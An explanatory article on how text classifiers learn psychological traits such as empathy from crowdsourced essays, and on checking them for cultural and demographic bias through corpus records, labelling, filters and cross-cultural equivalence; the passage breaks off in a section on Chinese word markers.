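# Cultural and demographic bias in text classifiers trained on crowdsourced essays, and how to validate language-based psychological measures across cultures

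## How a classifier learns a psychological trait from crowdsourced essays

A language-based measure turns a person's text into a score for a psychological trait or state, such as extraversion, depression or empathy. *Beyond rating scales* (Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz, 2023) contrasts it with psychology's usual tool, the rating scale, on which people pick a number for how well a statement or adjective describes them. Because a language-based measure uses people's own words, a researcher can score thousands of essays, therapy transcripts or social media posts without asking anyone to fill in a form.

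Computers have counted psychologically revealing words since the General Inquirer program of the 1960s (Low, Mair and colleagues, *Text Psychometrics*, 2026). Most current measures instead use programs that learn from examples. Such a program receives many texts, each with a known score for its writer, and adjusts its internal settings until it can roughly reproduce the scores from the words. Strictly, a classifier sorts texts into classes, but people also use the term for programs that output a number, as most empathy models do.

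A classifier learns to detect a trait such as empathy or depression from example texts. The writers are often paid online workers or students, usually in the United States, so the classifier learns how those people express the trait. It may not correctly score a student in Lagos or a patient in Chennai. Most of the strong evidence on this comes from social media posts, not essays.

### One corpus from start to finish

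In 2018 Buechel, Buffone and colleagues released the first public collection of texts for predicting empathy, described in *Modeling Empathy and Distress in Reaction to News Stories*. Two psychology undergraduates gathered 418 articles likely to move readers from popular news sites. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, answered questions about their demographics and personality and then read five random articles from the set.

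After each article, the workers rated their feelings on a scale that the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1987. They marked each of its fourteen adjectives from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Six of the adjectives (warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved, compassionate) measure empathy, meaning warm concern for someone who suffers. The other eight, including upset, alarmed and troubled, measure personal distress, which is the worker's own discomfort. The empathy score is the average of the six empathy ratings, so a worker who marks 5, 4, 6, 4, 5 and 5 gets 4.8. The score describes a passing reaction to one article, not how empathetic the worker generally is.

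The workers were then asked to write a message of 300 to 800 characters, either to a friend or as something they might post on social media. The median message had a total of 84 words and punctuation marks.

The survey took a median of 32 minutes and paid four dollars. Of the 403 people who finished, the researchers dropped 31 for ignoring the instructions, for example by copying from the article, which left 372 writers and 1,860 essays. One writer with an empathy score of 4.8 was sorry to hear of a couple's separation and hoped they could stay civil. Another, with a score of 1.0, mocked a man who had taken a pickaxe to Donald Trump's star on the Hollywood Walk of Fame ("Wow, what a great protest"). To score that essay correctly, a program has to recognize sarcasm about an American event.

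Earlier projects had asked outsiders to judge how empathetic a text sounded. Buechel and colleagues preferred the writer's own rating because they considered it closer to what the writer felt, though they accepted that one person's rating is noisier than an average over several judges. To check how noisy the ratings were, they randomly split the adjectives into halves, correlated the scores from the two halves, and repeated this a hundred times. The average correlation was .875 for empathy, so workers answered the adjectives consistently, but this doesn't show whether their answers match their essays.

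### Turning an essay into numbers

The next step was to predict the empathy score from the essay alone. A statistical model needs numbers as input, and there are three common ways to turn an essay into numbers.

The oldest method is to count words by category. A researcher lists words for a category such as sadness or the first person singular, and a program reports what share of a text's words are on the list. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, is the best-known collection of such lists. An 84-word essay with six uses of "I", "me" or "my" scores 7.1 percent on the first person singular. An advantage of this method is that anyone can check why a text got its score. But Low and colleagues point out that a list containing "worthless" misses "unworthy", and that a plain count treats "depressed" and "maybe I'm depressed" alike.

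Embeddings avoid the problem of missing synonyms. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word's position in a space where words with similar uses lie close together. A computer works out these positions from very large collections of text. Buechel and colleagues used existing embeddings built from a web crawl of about 600 billion words. Their simplest model made its predictions from the average of the embeddings of all the words in an essay. Averaging discards word order, which can change the meaning. Kjell and colleagues give the example of a patient who loves the therapy session with the therapist and a therapist who loves the patient in the session. The best model in the 2018 study by Buechel and colleagues was a small neural network that looked at runs of up to three neighbouring words. It improved the prediction of distress more than that of empathy, which the researchers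 took as a sign that word choice alone carries much of the information needed to predict empathy.

Since about 2018 most researchers have started from a pretrained language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. A model of this kind first trains on a huge body of text by guessing words that the developers have hidden. In the process it comes to give the same word different numbers in different company, so that playing a board game and getting played by a business partner no longer look alike. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to one task. The model condenses the essay into a single list of numbers *h*, and an added final layer computes the predicted score:

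ŷ = W·h + b

Training on the scored essays adjusts the weights W and bias b, and usually the rest of the model too. According to Low and colleagues, this usually requires thousands of scored texts, a number the news essays barely reach. It is hard to tell which words drove a particular score.

A large language model can also score essays directly, without a set of training essays. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Batson's six adjectives and an essay to score. Across 83 essays, its scores correlated at .581 with the writers' own. Such a model may avoid picking up the habits of one group of crowdworkers, but it still picks up those in its original training text.

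### Training, held-out essays and r

Training means choosing the model's numbers, its weights, so that predicted scores come close to the recorded ones. The simplest case is ridge regression, one of the three models that Buechel and colleagues tried. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features *x* of the text,

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and the computer picks the weights that minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + αΣw². The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, so that the model does not build its predictions on the quirks of a few essays. A feature that gets a substantial weight becomes a marker: a piece of text that the model treats as a sign of empathy. The procedure is indifferent to why the feature goes with the score. If the better-educated workers in a pool happened to rate themselves warmer and also wrote longer sentences, long sentences would become a marker of empathy.

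A model always looks good on the essays that set its weights, so researchers test it on essays they have held out. In ten-fold cross-validation they cut the collection into ten parts, train on nine, predict the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test. Buechel and colleagues did this after setting a tenth of the essays aside for design decisions. They measured accuracy by Pearson's correlation,

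r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where *x* is the predicted score, *y* the worker's own, and a bar marks an average. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The best model reached .404 for empathy and .444 for distress. Squaring .404 gives .16, so the predictions account for about a sixth of the variation in how empathetic the workers said they felt. That may do for comparing large sets of essays from similar writers, but it is thin ground for judging one person.

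The correlation r does not change when every prediction is off by the same amount, which matters a great deal when comparing groups. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1, 2 and 3 where the true scores are 5, 6 and 7. Every prediction is four points too low, but r is 1. A model could likewise rank Indian writers' essays quite well relative to one another and still score all of them a point too low. Hasan and colleagues recommend the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalises the difference between the averages and is only about .08 in their example.

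### Later versions of the corpus

The collection grew into a standard test. In 2021 Tafreshi and colleagues extended it for a shared task, a competition in which research teams predict the same hidden scores, at the WASSA workshop. The workshop ran further rounds up to 2024. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals*, a 2023 review by Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, since updated to May 2025, collects the results.

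| Version | Writers | Essays | Test essays | Highest r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 372 | 1,860 | cross-validation | .404 at release, .924 later |
| 2021 (also used in 2022) | 564 | 2,655 | 525 | .558 |
| 2023 | 140 | 1,100 | 100 | .563 |
| 2024 | 192 | 1,146 | 83 | .648 |

The .924 is hard to take at face value, since the same system scored only .505 and .563 on the next two versions. The .648 also calls for some caution, because it is the best of five training runs by Hasan and colleagues, whose median run reached .548. With only 83 test essays, the usual 95 percent interval around .648 runs from about .50 to .76.

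The versions also overlap more than the table suggests. Hasan and colleagues found that the 2021 training set includes the entire 2018 collection, and that the 2024 training set contains the 2023 training and validation essays, which total exactly 1,000 and so make up all of it. They also found 44 of the 100 test essays from 2023 in the 2024 validation set. A model they trained on the 2024 material beat the 2023 record, .576 to .563, but its training data included almost half of the test essays and their scores. Researchers still test new models on these essays. *UPLME* (2025), which also estimates the uncertainty of each of its scores, was tested on the sets of 525 and 83 essays.

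### Why a good r says nothing about other writers

A high r on held-out essays shows that the model has found patterns that recur in essays it was not trained on, so it has done more than memorise. But the held-out essays come from the same marketplace, follow the same instructions about the same articles, and are paired with self-ratings on the same scale. Any habit shared by the whole pool therefore appears in both the training and test essays, and a model that relies on it scores better in cross-validation.

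Suppose American workers who felt strong concern tended to write "heartbreaking", and the model learned the word as a marker of concern. It would then score too low any writers elsewhere who feel the same concern but keep that word for a death in the family. The cross-validated r would not change, because none of their essays are in the ten parts of the data used to calculate it. Low and colleagues therefore list robustness to dataset shift, meaning accuracy on texts that differ from the training texts in time, population or language, as a property that needs its own test.

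The figure may overstate how well the model does, even for the original pool. Each worker wrote five essays, and Buechel and colleagues do not mention keeping each worker's essays together when they split the data. If they did not, the model may have trained on four of a worker's essays and then scored the fifth.

Accuracy also depends on what people were asked to write. Kjell and colleagues cite correlations of .72 between language-based scores and rating scales, and up to .85 with large language models. Those correlations come from people answering open questions about their own state of mind, which is a far more direct prompt than a news story about strangers.

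### Construct, criterion and bias

The construct is the trait or state that a score is meant to capture. In the news essays, it is concern for someone in need, felt just after reading. In other datasets, "empathy" means different things. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 prediction tasks from nine English datasets. Some of these datasets label how a person on a mental health forum responds to someone else's post, so a model trained on them learns to detect a kind of response rather than a feeling. The precision of a task's definition of empathy helped to predict how useful its model was for the other tasks.

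The criterion is the independent record that a model is trained on or evaluated against, here the worker's Batson score. It doesn't always match the text. Hasan and colleagues quote an essay that begins "After reading the article, my heart just breaks for the people", whose writer reported the lowest possible empathy, 1.0. The writer of a flat summary of a Chinese mining disaster reported 7.0. They treat both as labelling errors, and careless clicking is a likely cause, but people may also feel one thing and write another. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relation between people's self-reported empathy and how empathetically they communicated, as judged by a language model. That study measured general disposition and conversation, so it is only suggestive about how momentary feelings relate to essays.

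In testing, bias is a systematic difference in scores between people who have the same standing on the construct but belong to different groups. If S is the score and θ is a person's true standing, a measure is biased between groups A and B when the average S at some level of θ differs between them. Random error does not count as bias. In *Cross-Cultural Research Methods in Psychology*, van de Vijver (2015) stresses that bias arises in a comparison and is not a fixed property of the instrument. For example, a classifier can be unbiased when used to compare people from Ohio and Oregon but biased when used to compare people from Ohio and Lagos.

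He and van de Vijver (2012), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research*, sort bias by its source. Construct bias means that the construct being measured, or the behaviour associated with it, differs between groups. They cite a study in which depressed Chinese outpatients mainly reported bodily complaints, while Australian patients more often emphasised low mood and anxious thoughts. A classifier that learned depression from essays about sadness and hopelessness would give a low depression score to a depressed writer who describes headaches and exhaustion.

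Method bias comes from how researchers gathered the data, including who took part, what the instructions were, and how people use a rating scale. If the news task were run in a place where people write English mostly at school and in the office, many might write a message to a friend almost as a formal letter, and nearly every emotional marker would become less frequent. He and van de Vijver note that method bias tends to shift scores overall, so it is easy to mistake for a real difference between cultures.

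Item bias affects a single question or, in text, a single marker. If "sorry" adds points for empathy and one group of writers uses it as a routine courtesy, that group's scores rise even though its members are no more concerned for others. The other markers may still work well for that group.

### Country, culture, language and demographic group

The term "cross-cultural" is loose and often means a comparison of countries. Language can also vary among people who all write in English. For example, a nurse in Ohio, a software engineer in Bengaluru who speaks Kannada at home, and a trader in Kano whose first language is Hausa write different varieties of English, and English is a second language for the engineer and the trader.

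A writer's country is where they live. Culture is the set of shared habits and meanings, including what one says to a friend about a stranger's misfortune, and it does not follow national borders. India and Nigeria each hold many cultures, and a Nigerian family in Houston may keep much of its own. Demographic groups, such as those defined by age, gender, education, income or race, exist within and across countries and cultures, so a measure can fail for one of these groups even if it is used only in the United States.

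When the average scores of American, Indian and Nigerian essays differ, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a culture as they can to a drug or a placebo, so, as van de Vijver argues, cultural groups also differ in other ways that may explain the result just as well. Schooling is an obvious one. Indians and Nigerians who do paid writing tasks in English are probably better educated and more urban than most of their compatriots, so their essays can't be taken to represent either country as a whole.

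A fact about a country can't be assumed to hold for each person in it. Van de Vijver points out that some proportion of women in every country are pregnant, but that proportion does not describe any individual woman. Similarly, a country's individualism score does not justify adjusting the empathy score of a particular writer from that country.

### A real difference or a biased score

Suppose a model trained on the news essays gives American writers an average of 4.4 and Indian writers 3.8. The Indian writers may have felt less, perhaps because the stories were about American celebrities and crimes, or they may have felt just as much but written with more reserve. If they felt less and also wrote with more reserve, the gap of 0.6 is only partly real. Equal averages would not show that the two groups felt the same, because bias can hide a real difference as easily as it can create a false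 one.

Asking the new writers to fill in Batson's scale as well helps, but groups differ in how readily they agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale, regardless of what they feel. Statistical corrections exist for these response styles, but He and van de Vijver warn that such corrections can also erase genuine differences between groups when answers reflect both response style and actual feelings.

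For this reason van de Vijver considers full comparability of scores easier to disprove than to prove. Researchers can at best measure likely sources of bias, such as a wish to make a good impression or unfamiliarity with the task, and test whether they explain the gap. If the gap persists once these are held constant, a real difference becomes more plausible, though an unmeasured source of bias could still explain it.

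## Checking who wrote the training essays and how they were labelled

Anyone planning to use an existing classifier can start checking it without collecting new data. The records of the training essays usually show who wrote them, what instructions the writers had, whose work the researchers excluded, and who supplied the scores. If the records don't identify a group, users can't compare it with others.

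### The writers

*Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022) is one of the better documented collections of news essays. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States did the 2018 task with some of its articles, then discussed each article with another worker in a text chat. *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) lists the resulting 1,000 essays, written by 75 people, as the training set for that year's competition.

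Those 75 people were 44 men and 31 women, with an average age of 35 and an average income of about $58,000. Fifty-six were white (75 percent), eight Hispanic (11 percent), six Black (8 percent) and four Asian or Pacific Islander (5 percent). In the 2020 census, about 58 percent of Americans were white and not Hispanic, 19 percent were Hispanic and 12 percent were Black. All 75 had finished high school, and 43 (57 percent) had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with roughly 38 percent of American adults aged 25 and over.

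Six Black writers are too few for any useful check. Suppose the classifier's average error differs from writer to writer with a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale. With 56 white writers, a researcher can estimate the group's average error to within about 0.27 points at 95 percent confidence. With six Black writers, the margin is about 1.05 points, so the researcher could miss that the classifier scores Black writers half a point too low. Omitaomu and colleagues found the racial groups too small for statistically significant results.

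Their published figures don't cover first language, region or politics, though politics probably mattered in the sarcastic essay about Donald Trump's star. If most workers in a pool have similar political views, a classifier can learn to associate naming certain politicians with low empathy.

The essays are also unevenly spread over the writers. The average worker took part in 13 conversations, but one took part in 88. Each conversation started with an essay from both partners, so that person may have written 88 of the 1,000 essays, more than the six Black writers would have produced together at the average rate. One way to express this is the effective number of writers,

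(Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ²

where nᵢ is the number of essays by writer i. It equals 75 if everyone wrote equally often. With one writer at 88 it can't exceed about 53, even if the other 74 shared the remaining essays equally.

The 2024 test set is similar, with 83 essays from 34 people. The interval of .50 to .76 for the best result on those essays was calculated as if they were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. More writers seem to help. Giorgi and colleagues also trained their own baseline on essays from earlier years, and it reached an r of .629 for empathy, compared with .523 for the best of the seven competing teams. Giorgi and colleagues attribute this to the extra data.

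Training sets also differ in who wrote them. The "Essays" collection, which James Pennebaker and Laura King published in 1999, is still a standard test for programs that predict personality. *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior* (Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues, 2022) reports that it contains 2,468 student texts averaging 672 words. The study also used posts by 8,675 members of PersonalityCafe, an online forum, who had each stated their own Myers-Briggs type. People who join a forum about personality types may well describe themselves in the vocabulary of those types. One earlier system got 77 percent of the labels right on the forum posts and 61 percent on the student essays. The forum's vocabulary may explain some of that gap, but the labels and text lengths also differ.

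The most recent example is *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events through Prolific, another marketplace for paid online studies. It uses them to test how well large language models understand emotions, not to train a classifier. All the writers live in the United Kingdom or the United States, most in the United Kingdom, and the largest age group is 30 to 39.

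### The writing prompt

For *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu and colleagues gave writers only the 100 articles about negative events that had drawn the most empathy and distress from the 2018 workers. This makes sense if the aim is to get emotional text, but it excluded any article that would have moved readers in Kano but not the 2018 workers. The workers also knew in advance that the news would be bad, and Omitaomu and colleagues acknowledge that some reactions may be made up.

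The instruction can favour some people's writing style. Buechel and colleagues asked for a message to friends, which suits people who already write to their friends in English about how the news makes them feel. A software engineer in Bengaluru may message friends in a mixture of Kannada and English, and may phone them when something sad happens. She can still do the task, but unlike an American worker who writes such messages every week, she has to invent one. Her essay will probably be stiffer, which can lower her score.

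The 2018 workers had also rated themselves on words such as "tender" and "softhearted" before writing, and they may have used some of these words only because they had just seen them. People with a smaller English vocabulary have more reason to reuse the words, so the same word could be a weaker sign of concern in their essays.

The students wrote down their thoughts as they came, in a stream of consciousness. Their texts are about eight times as long as the typical news essay and are not about a stranger's suffering. This kind of writing is easiest for people who are comfortable sharing unedited thoughts with a researcher. A shy, introverted student could write just as guarded a text as a student who is not introverted but whose family keeps personal matters private.

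Sun and colleagues had a chatbot ask people guided questions instead of letting them write freely. It asked what had happened, what they were trying to do, what they wanted or needed, how the situation left them feeling, and whether they had felt in control. These questions steer people towards personal goals and control. Someone who thinks of a family quarrel mainly in terms of duties has to recast it before answering. GPT-4o then joined the answers into a story with few changes, and the writers corrected it where necessary, so the transitions between sentences are partly GPT-4o's.

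Some prompts don't ask writers about their own feelings. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people read Reddit posts about problems with partners, family or work and were told to write the best empathic response they could, as if they were close friends of the poster. Such a response shows what the writer thinks a good reply looks like, and a writer who feels nothing can still write a very good one.

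It helps to get the exact wording of the essay prompt and to note its topic, imagined audience and length limit, and whether it asks writers to describe their feelings. If the classifier will be used on other kinds of writing, such as complaints to a bank or messages to a counsellor, that difference alone is a reason to expect lower accuracy, even for American writers.

### The filters

Researchers exclude people before and after they write their essays because bots, inattentive workers and copied text distort the scores. But most filters remove more people from some groups than from others.

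Sun and colleagues required participants to have English as both their first and primary language, speak it fluently, live in one of the two countries, and have an approval rate above 90 percent and more than 50 earlier submissions on Prolific. They limited residence to keep English proficiency comparable. A nurse from Kerala who has worked in London for twenty years would meet the residence rule but fail the first-language rule. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Anglo-American culture shapes the emotion vocabulary in their data. The submissions rule also matters, because people with more than 50 submissions have had a lot of practice working out what researchers want.

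Requiring only fluency is a looser rule, but it leaves unclear who judges fluency. Freelancers on Upwork wrote the replies to the Reddit posts. They had to be fluent in English and hold at least a bachelor's degree in psychology or a related field. The researchers recruited 33 people and kept 27. They dropped the other six, 18 percent of the sample, because of formatting problems, which have little to do with empathy.

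In *Empathic Conversations*, 110 workers did the first task and 92 passed. The other 18 (16 percent) had not completed the survey, had filled it in at random or had not written what the researchers called proper essays. Buechel and colleagues removed about half that share in 2018. What counts as a proper essay is partly subjective. Someone who learned at school to answer questions about a text by summarising it may write a careful summary, which can look like copying from the article.

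Another 17 workers passed but did not take part in the conversations. Each chat needed two people online at once, so the researchers announced time slots and had to send away workers who waited more than ten minutes without finding a partner. Only 25 of the 92 filled in a sheet listing when they were available. People with fixed working hours or small children probably found it harder to take part, although nobody decided to exclude them.

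Checks on writing behaviour can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues flagged submissions for pasted text, unusual typing speed or unusual length, then reviewed them by hand. A person who drafts in another program, with a dictionary open, will trigger the paste check more often than someone who types straight into the box. Manual review reduces this problem if the reviewer considers that explanation.

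Small differences in pass rates add up over several filters. If each of three filters passes 90 percent of first-language writers and 75 percent of second-language writers, 73 percent of the first group remain at the end and only 42 percent of the second. Researchers can detect this if they record how many people from each group entered and passed each filter, rather than only a single total such as 18 out of 110.

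### Self-ratings and outside ratings

A score can come from the writer or from someone who reads the text. Omitaomu and colleagues collected both kinds and also asked the chat partners for ratings, so the same people have three empathy scores. They trained models to predict each score from the text.

| Who gave the score | What they scored | r of the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | Own feelings after reading, on Batson's scale | .560 |
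| The chat partner | The other person's empathy over the whole chat, from 1 to 7 | .268 and .115, one for each partner |
| Three other workers | Empathy in each message of the chat, from 1 to 5 | .771 |

Models predict outside ratings best, but this doesn't show that outside ratings are the better criterion. The outside raters and the model had only the text, while the writer also knew how she felt, which the text may not show. The .771 may also be too high, because the researchers split the messages at random, so messages from one chat could end up in both the training and the test set.

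The three empathy scores barely agree. People's self-rated empathy correlated with their partner's rating of them at .125 for the person who opened the chat and .35 for the other person. Self-ratings did not correlate significantly with the outside raters' scores. A classifier trained on outside ratings therefore measures how empathetic a text sounds to a certain kind of reader, and it would be wrong to present its score as what the writer felt.

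The choice of label can change which group looks more emotional. Workers over 35 reported less empathy and less distress than younger ones, but the outside raters saw stronger emotion and more self-disclosure in the older workers' messages.

Outside raters also disagree with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For empathy it was .274. By filtering the ratings and averaging differently, Omitaomu and colleagues could get it above .7, but they describe this as a common form of "alpha hacking" and leave the choice to users of the data.

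Their raters were the same workers who had taken part in the chats, although people rarely rated their own conversations. Higher agreement within such a group would not remove the problem, since raters with the same background can agree on a misreading. Sharing the writer's background does not guarantee a correct reading either. When British and American observers named the writers' emotions in the stories collected by Sun and colleagues, they did fairly well on anger, with an F1 score of .69, and poorly on guilt, with .25. (F1 combines the share of named emotions that were correct with the share of correct emotions that were named, and 1 is perfect.) These observers came from the same two countries as the writers, so observers from elsewhere may make more mistakes.

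Raters also need a rule for what counts as empathy. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* scores people higher for encouraging others to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding, and lower for giving unasked-for advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing emotions. In cultures where friends show care by offering practical help or describing how they got through the same trouble, a warm reply would lose points. A brief coaching session with a language model raised people's scores, so the scores partly measure whether someone has learned this way of replying.

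Language models can now rate texts too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts and crowdworkers under four rating frameworks. The models' reliability approached the level of agreement among experts and exceeded that of the crowdworkers. That is a good reason to prefer models to crowdworkers for applying a given standard, but it doesn't show whether the experts' standard suits the people who wrote the texts.

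### How a skewed scale passes its error on

Self-ratings don't depend on an outside reader, but people use rating scales differently. One cause is the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them. A student who is on time nine days out of ten may call himself careless at a school where everyone is always on time, and reliable at a school where hardly anyone is. This is a bigger problem for personality questions ("I am organised") than for Batson's adjectives, which describe a feeling at one moment. Kerz and colleagues used student essays with yes-or-no labels for each trait. If the cutoff is the sample average, "extraverted" only means more extraverted than the average student in that sample.

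Response styles, such as a preference for one end of the scale, affect both kinds of question. All fourteen of Batson's adjectives are scored in the same direction, so a worker who prefers high numbers gets high scores for both empathy and distress. Such preferences may account for part of the .451 correlation between the two scores in the 2018 data. They also inflate the split-half reliability of .875, since they affect both halves of the scale.

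A classifier trained on such ratings learns the habit along with the feeling. Write a worker's rating as

y = θ + δ + e

where θ is the concern the worker felt, δ is the shift that is typical of the worker's group, and e is random error. A model that minimises squared error approaches the average rating of people who write a text with features x, which is

E(y | x) = E(θ | x) + E(δ | x)

Suppose half the writers in a training set are American, with δ = 0, and half are British, with δ = −0.8 because they avoid high numbers. Both groups feel the same concern on average. If only the British writers in the set use "whilst", the model learns to subtract 0.8 from the score of any essay that contains the word, even if an American wrote it.

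Checking the scores against the self-ratings would not reveal this, because both are 0.8 too low for the British essays and so match perfectly. Without any clues to nationality, the model would subtract the average shift of 0.4 from everyone. Two writers with the same concern would then get the same score, as they should from an unbiased measure. But compared with the self-ratings, the scores would look biased, 0.4 too high for the British and 0.4 too low for the Americans.

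Tay, Woo and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, call a classifier biased if it gives different scores to groups with the same ground truth, or if it is more accurate for one group than another. Ground truth is the usual machine learning term for the recorded scores, though Tay and colleagues stress that these may not be true. They list group differences in the recorded scores as one possible source of bias. However, a gap in self-ratings does not prove bias. Women on average report more extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism than men, and a classifier that reproduces this gap may be picking up a real difference.

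If the individual answers are available, a researcher can start with a check that takes a few minutes, counting how often people in each group chose 1 or 7 across all fourteen adjectives and how often they gave every adjective a high rating. A large difference between groups is only a warning that they may use the scale differently, since people who were deeply moved by an article also choose 7.

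### Comparing two sets of essays

Much of this also applies when researchers compare essays from two countries. A 2025 framework, *Bridging Cultures in the Era of Big Data*, sets out five kinds of equivalence for machine learning on social media posts in different languages, in the order the work is done. Source equivalence and sample equivalence concern how the texts came about, input equivalence concerns the text as the model receives it, psychological-ground-truth equivalence concerns the scores, and model-performance equivalence concerns the accuracy of the predictions. The first two need some adapting for essays, because researchers commission essays but collect social media posts that already exist.

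For essays, source equivalence can mean that both groups wrote on comparable occasions, with the same kind of topic, audience, length and pay. Giving everyone the same article is not always enough. Americans know the Hollywood Walk of Fame and may have opinions about it, while many Nigerians would not be familiar with it. Local stories that each group finds equally sad may be more comparable, but the two sets of essays will then contain different names, places and events, which may affect a classifier's output. Researchers can use some shared and some local articles and check whether the difference between the countries depends on the type of article.

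Sample equivalence can mean matching the writers on age, sex and education, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to country, or trying to represent each country's population. These two aims conflict. If 57 percent of the American writers have a bachelor's degree, a matched group of Nigerians will be much further from the average Nigerian than the Americans are from the average American. Matching is better for finding out whether the classifier works differently in the two countries, while representative samples are better for estimating how well it will work on the people it is going to score.

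Two existing collections usually differ in prompt and kind of writer as well as country. If the American texts are news essays by crowdworkers and the Indian texts are stream-of-consciousness writing by students, no statistical method can separate the effects of these three differences afterwards.

### A completed inspection sheet

Omitaomu and colleagues published a datasheet with their corpus. A datasheet answers a standard list of questions about a dataset, a format that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. One question is whether the data are a representative sample of some larger set, and the answer given is "n.a." (not applicable). Anyone who wants to use a classifier trained on these essays for other people has to answer that question, so the sheet below adds what the records imply for such use.

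| Item | On record for *Empathic Conversations* | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 75 Mechanical Turk workers in the US; 44 men, 31 women; ages 19 to 62 | No evidence about other countries, and little about older people |
| Race | 56 white, 8 Hispanic, 6 Black, 4 Asian or Pacific Islander, 1 other | Accuracy for any group except white writers needs new data |
| Education | 43 with a bachelor's degree or more; all finished high school | Untested on people with little schooling |
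| First language, region, politics | No published figures | Ask the research team before assuming anything |
| Essays per writer | 1,000 in total; about 13 each, up to 88 from one person | Keep each writer's essays together when splitting the data |
| Dates | June to November 2019 | Too early for text from ChatGPT; some topics have aged |
| Articles | 100 on negative events, those that moved the 2018 workers most | Says nothing about empathy for good news |
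| Instruction | Thoughts and feelings about the article, 300 to 800 characters | Expect lower accuracy on texts that don't ask for feelings |
| Filters | 110 workers started, 92 passed, 75 took part | No breakdown by group, so the effect on the mix of writers is unknown |
| Empathy scores | Writer, chat partner, and three outside workers from the same pool | Name the one the classifier learned from |
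| Agreement of outside raters | Alpha of .274 for empathy | Too low to rely on one rater's score for one message |
| Loose ends | 79 sets of personality and demographic answers for 75 workers | Find out who the other four are before analysing groups |

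## Checking whether the trait is put into words the same way elsewhere

An inspection sheet shows a researcher whose writing habits a classifier may have picked up, but not whether people elsewhere share those habits. Before collecting any new essays, the researcher can learn much about that from earlier studies and from people who know the target population.

### Three possible answers

A university in Chennai might want to use an American depression classifier on its students' essays. The simplest possibility is that its students experience depression much as American students do and describe it in the same words. The classifier's markers should then apply to their essays too, and the researcher can move on to measuring the classifier's accuracy.

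The students may instead have the same condition but describe it differently, for example by complaining about exams and headaches. In that case, the researcher can keep the questionnaire used as the criterion but has to retrain the classifier on local essays.

The trait itself may also differ. What people in Chennai recognise as depression may include experiences that the American questionnaire leaves out. Training on new essays doesn't solve this if the scores still come from the old questionnaire, because the classifier would only get better at predicting answers to the wrong questions. The researcher has to revise the questionnaire first, and comparing the two countries' average scores makes no sense until then.

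A simple formula shows what can differ for a single marker. If m is the marker's share of the words in a text and θ is the writer's standing on the trait, then within one group

E(m | θ) = a + b·θ

Here a is how often people in the group use the marker when θ is zero, and b is how much their use of it increases with the trait. The marker works the same way in two groups if both numbers match. If only a differs, as when one group writes "sorry" out of courtesy, every score in that group shifts by the same amount. If b differs, the marker is a weaker sign of the trait in one group, or no sign at all. For example, frequent use of "I" is associated with depression among White Americans but not among Black Americans. If the trait itself differs, the groups have no common θ and the formula can't compare them. Some markers in a classifier may work the same way across groups while others don't, so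 the researcher has to check each one.

### "I" and "we" in China

Individualism means putting one's own goals ahead of the group's, and collectivism means the reverse. Several studies have used "I" as a marker of individualism and "we" as a marker of collectivism. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm and colleagues tested these markers in China. Talhelm's *What a billion words on China's Twitter reveal* describes their data, over a billion words by 800,000 users of Weibo, a platform for short posts. The researchers assigned the users to provinces and to prefectures, which are similar to American counties.

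The study tested the theory that people in the rice-growing south would be more collectivistic than people in the wheat-growing north, because growing paddy rice took more labour than growing wheat and relied on irrigation that neighbours shared. The south is also richer on average, so if wealth makes people individualistic, the opposite should be true.

The researchers counted words in categories from LIWC and in some of their own. People in rice areas used fewer "universalism" words, such as "humanity" and "the people", which refer to broad rather than close relationships. They also used fewer words for reasoning, such as "therefore" and "analyze", and more words of agreement, such as "that's right". Most of the differences held among prefectures along the border between rice and wheat farming, which have similar climates and histories. On Twitter in Japan, people in rice areas again used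 fewer universalism and reasoning words, but not more words of agreement.

Such patterns are informative only if the categories really measure culture. Talhelm describes three checks in a companion article, *Can we use people's words to test for psychological differences?* The researchers correlated each region's word use with things that earlier studies had linked to collectivism: three-generation households, tight social norms, few divorces, and holistic thinking on laboratory tasks. They also repeated the rice-wheat comparison using only Mandarin-speaking areas, and again without the Cantonese-speaking provinces, in case dialects explained the results. Finally, they tested whether people who use one word in a category also tend to use the others, which the KR20 statistic measures:

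KR20 = k/(k − 1) · (1 − Σpq/σ²)

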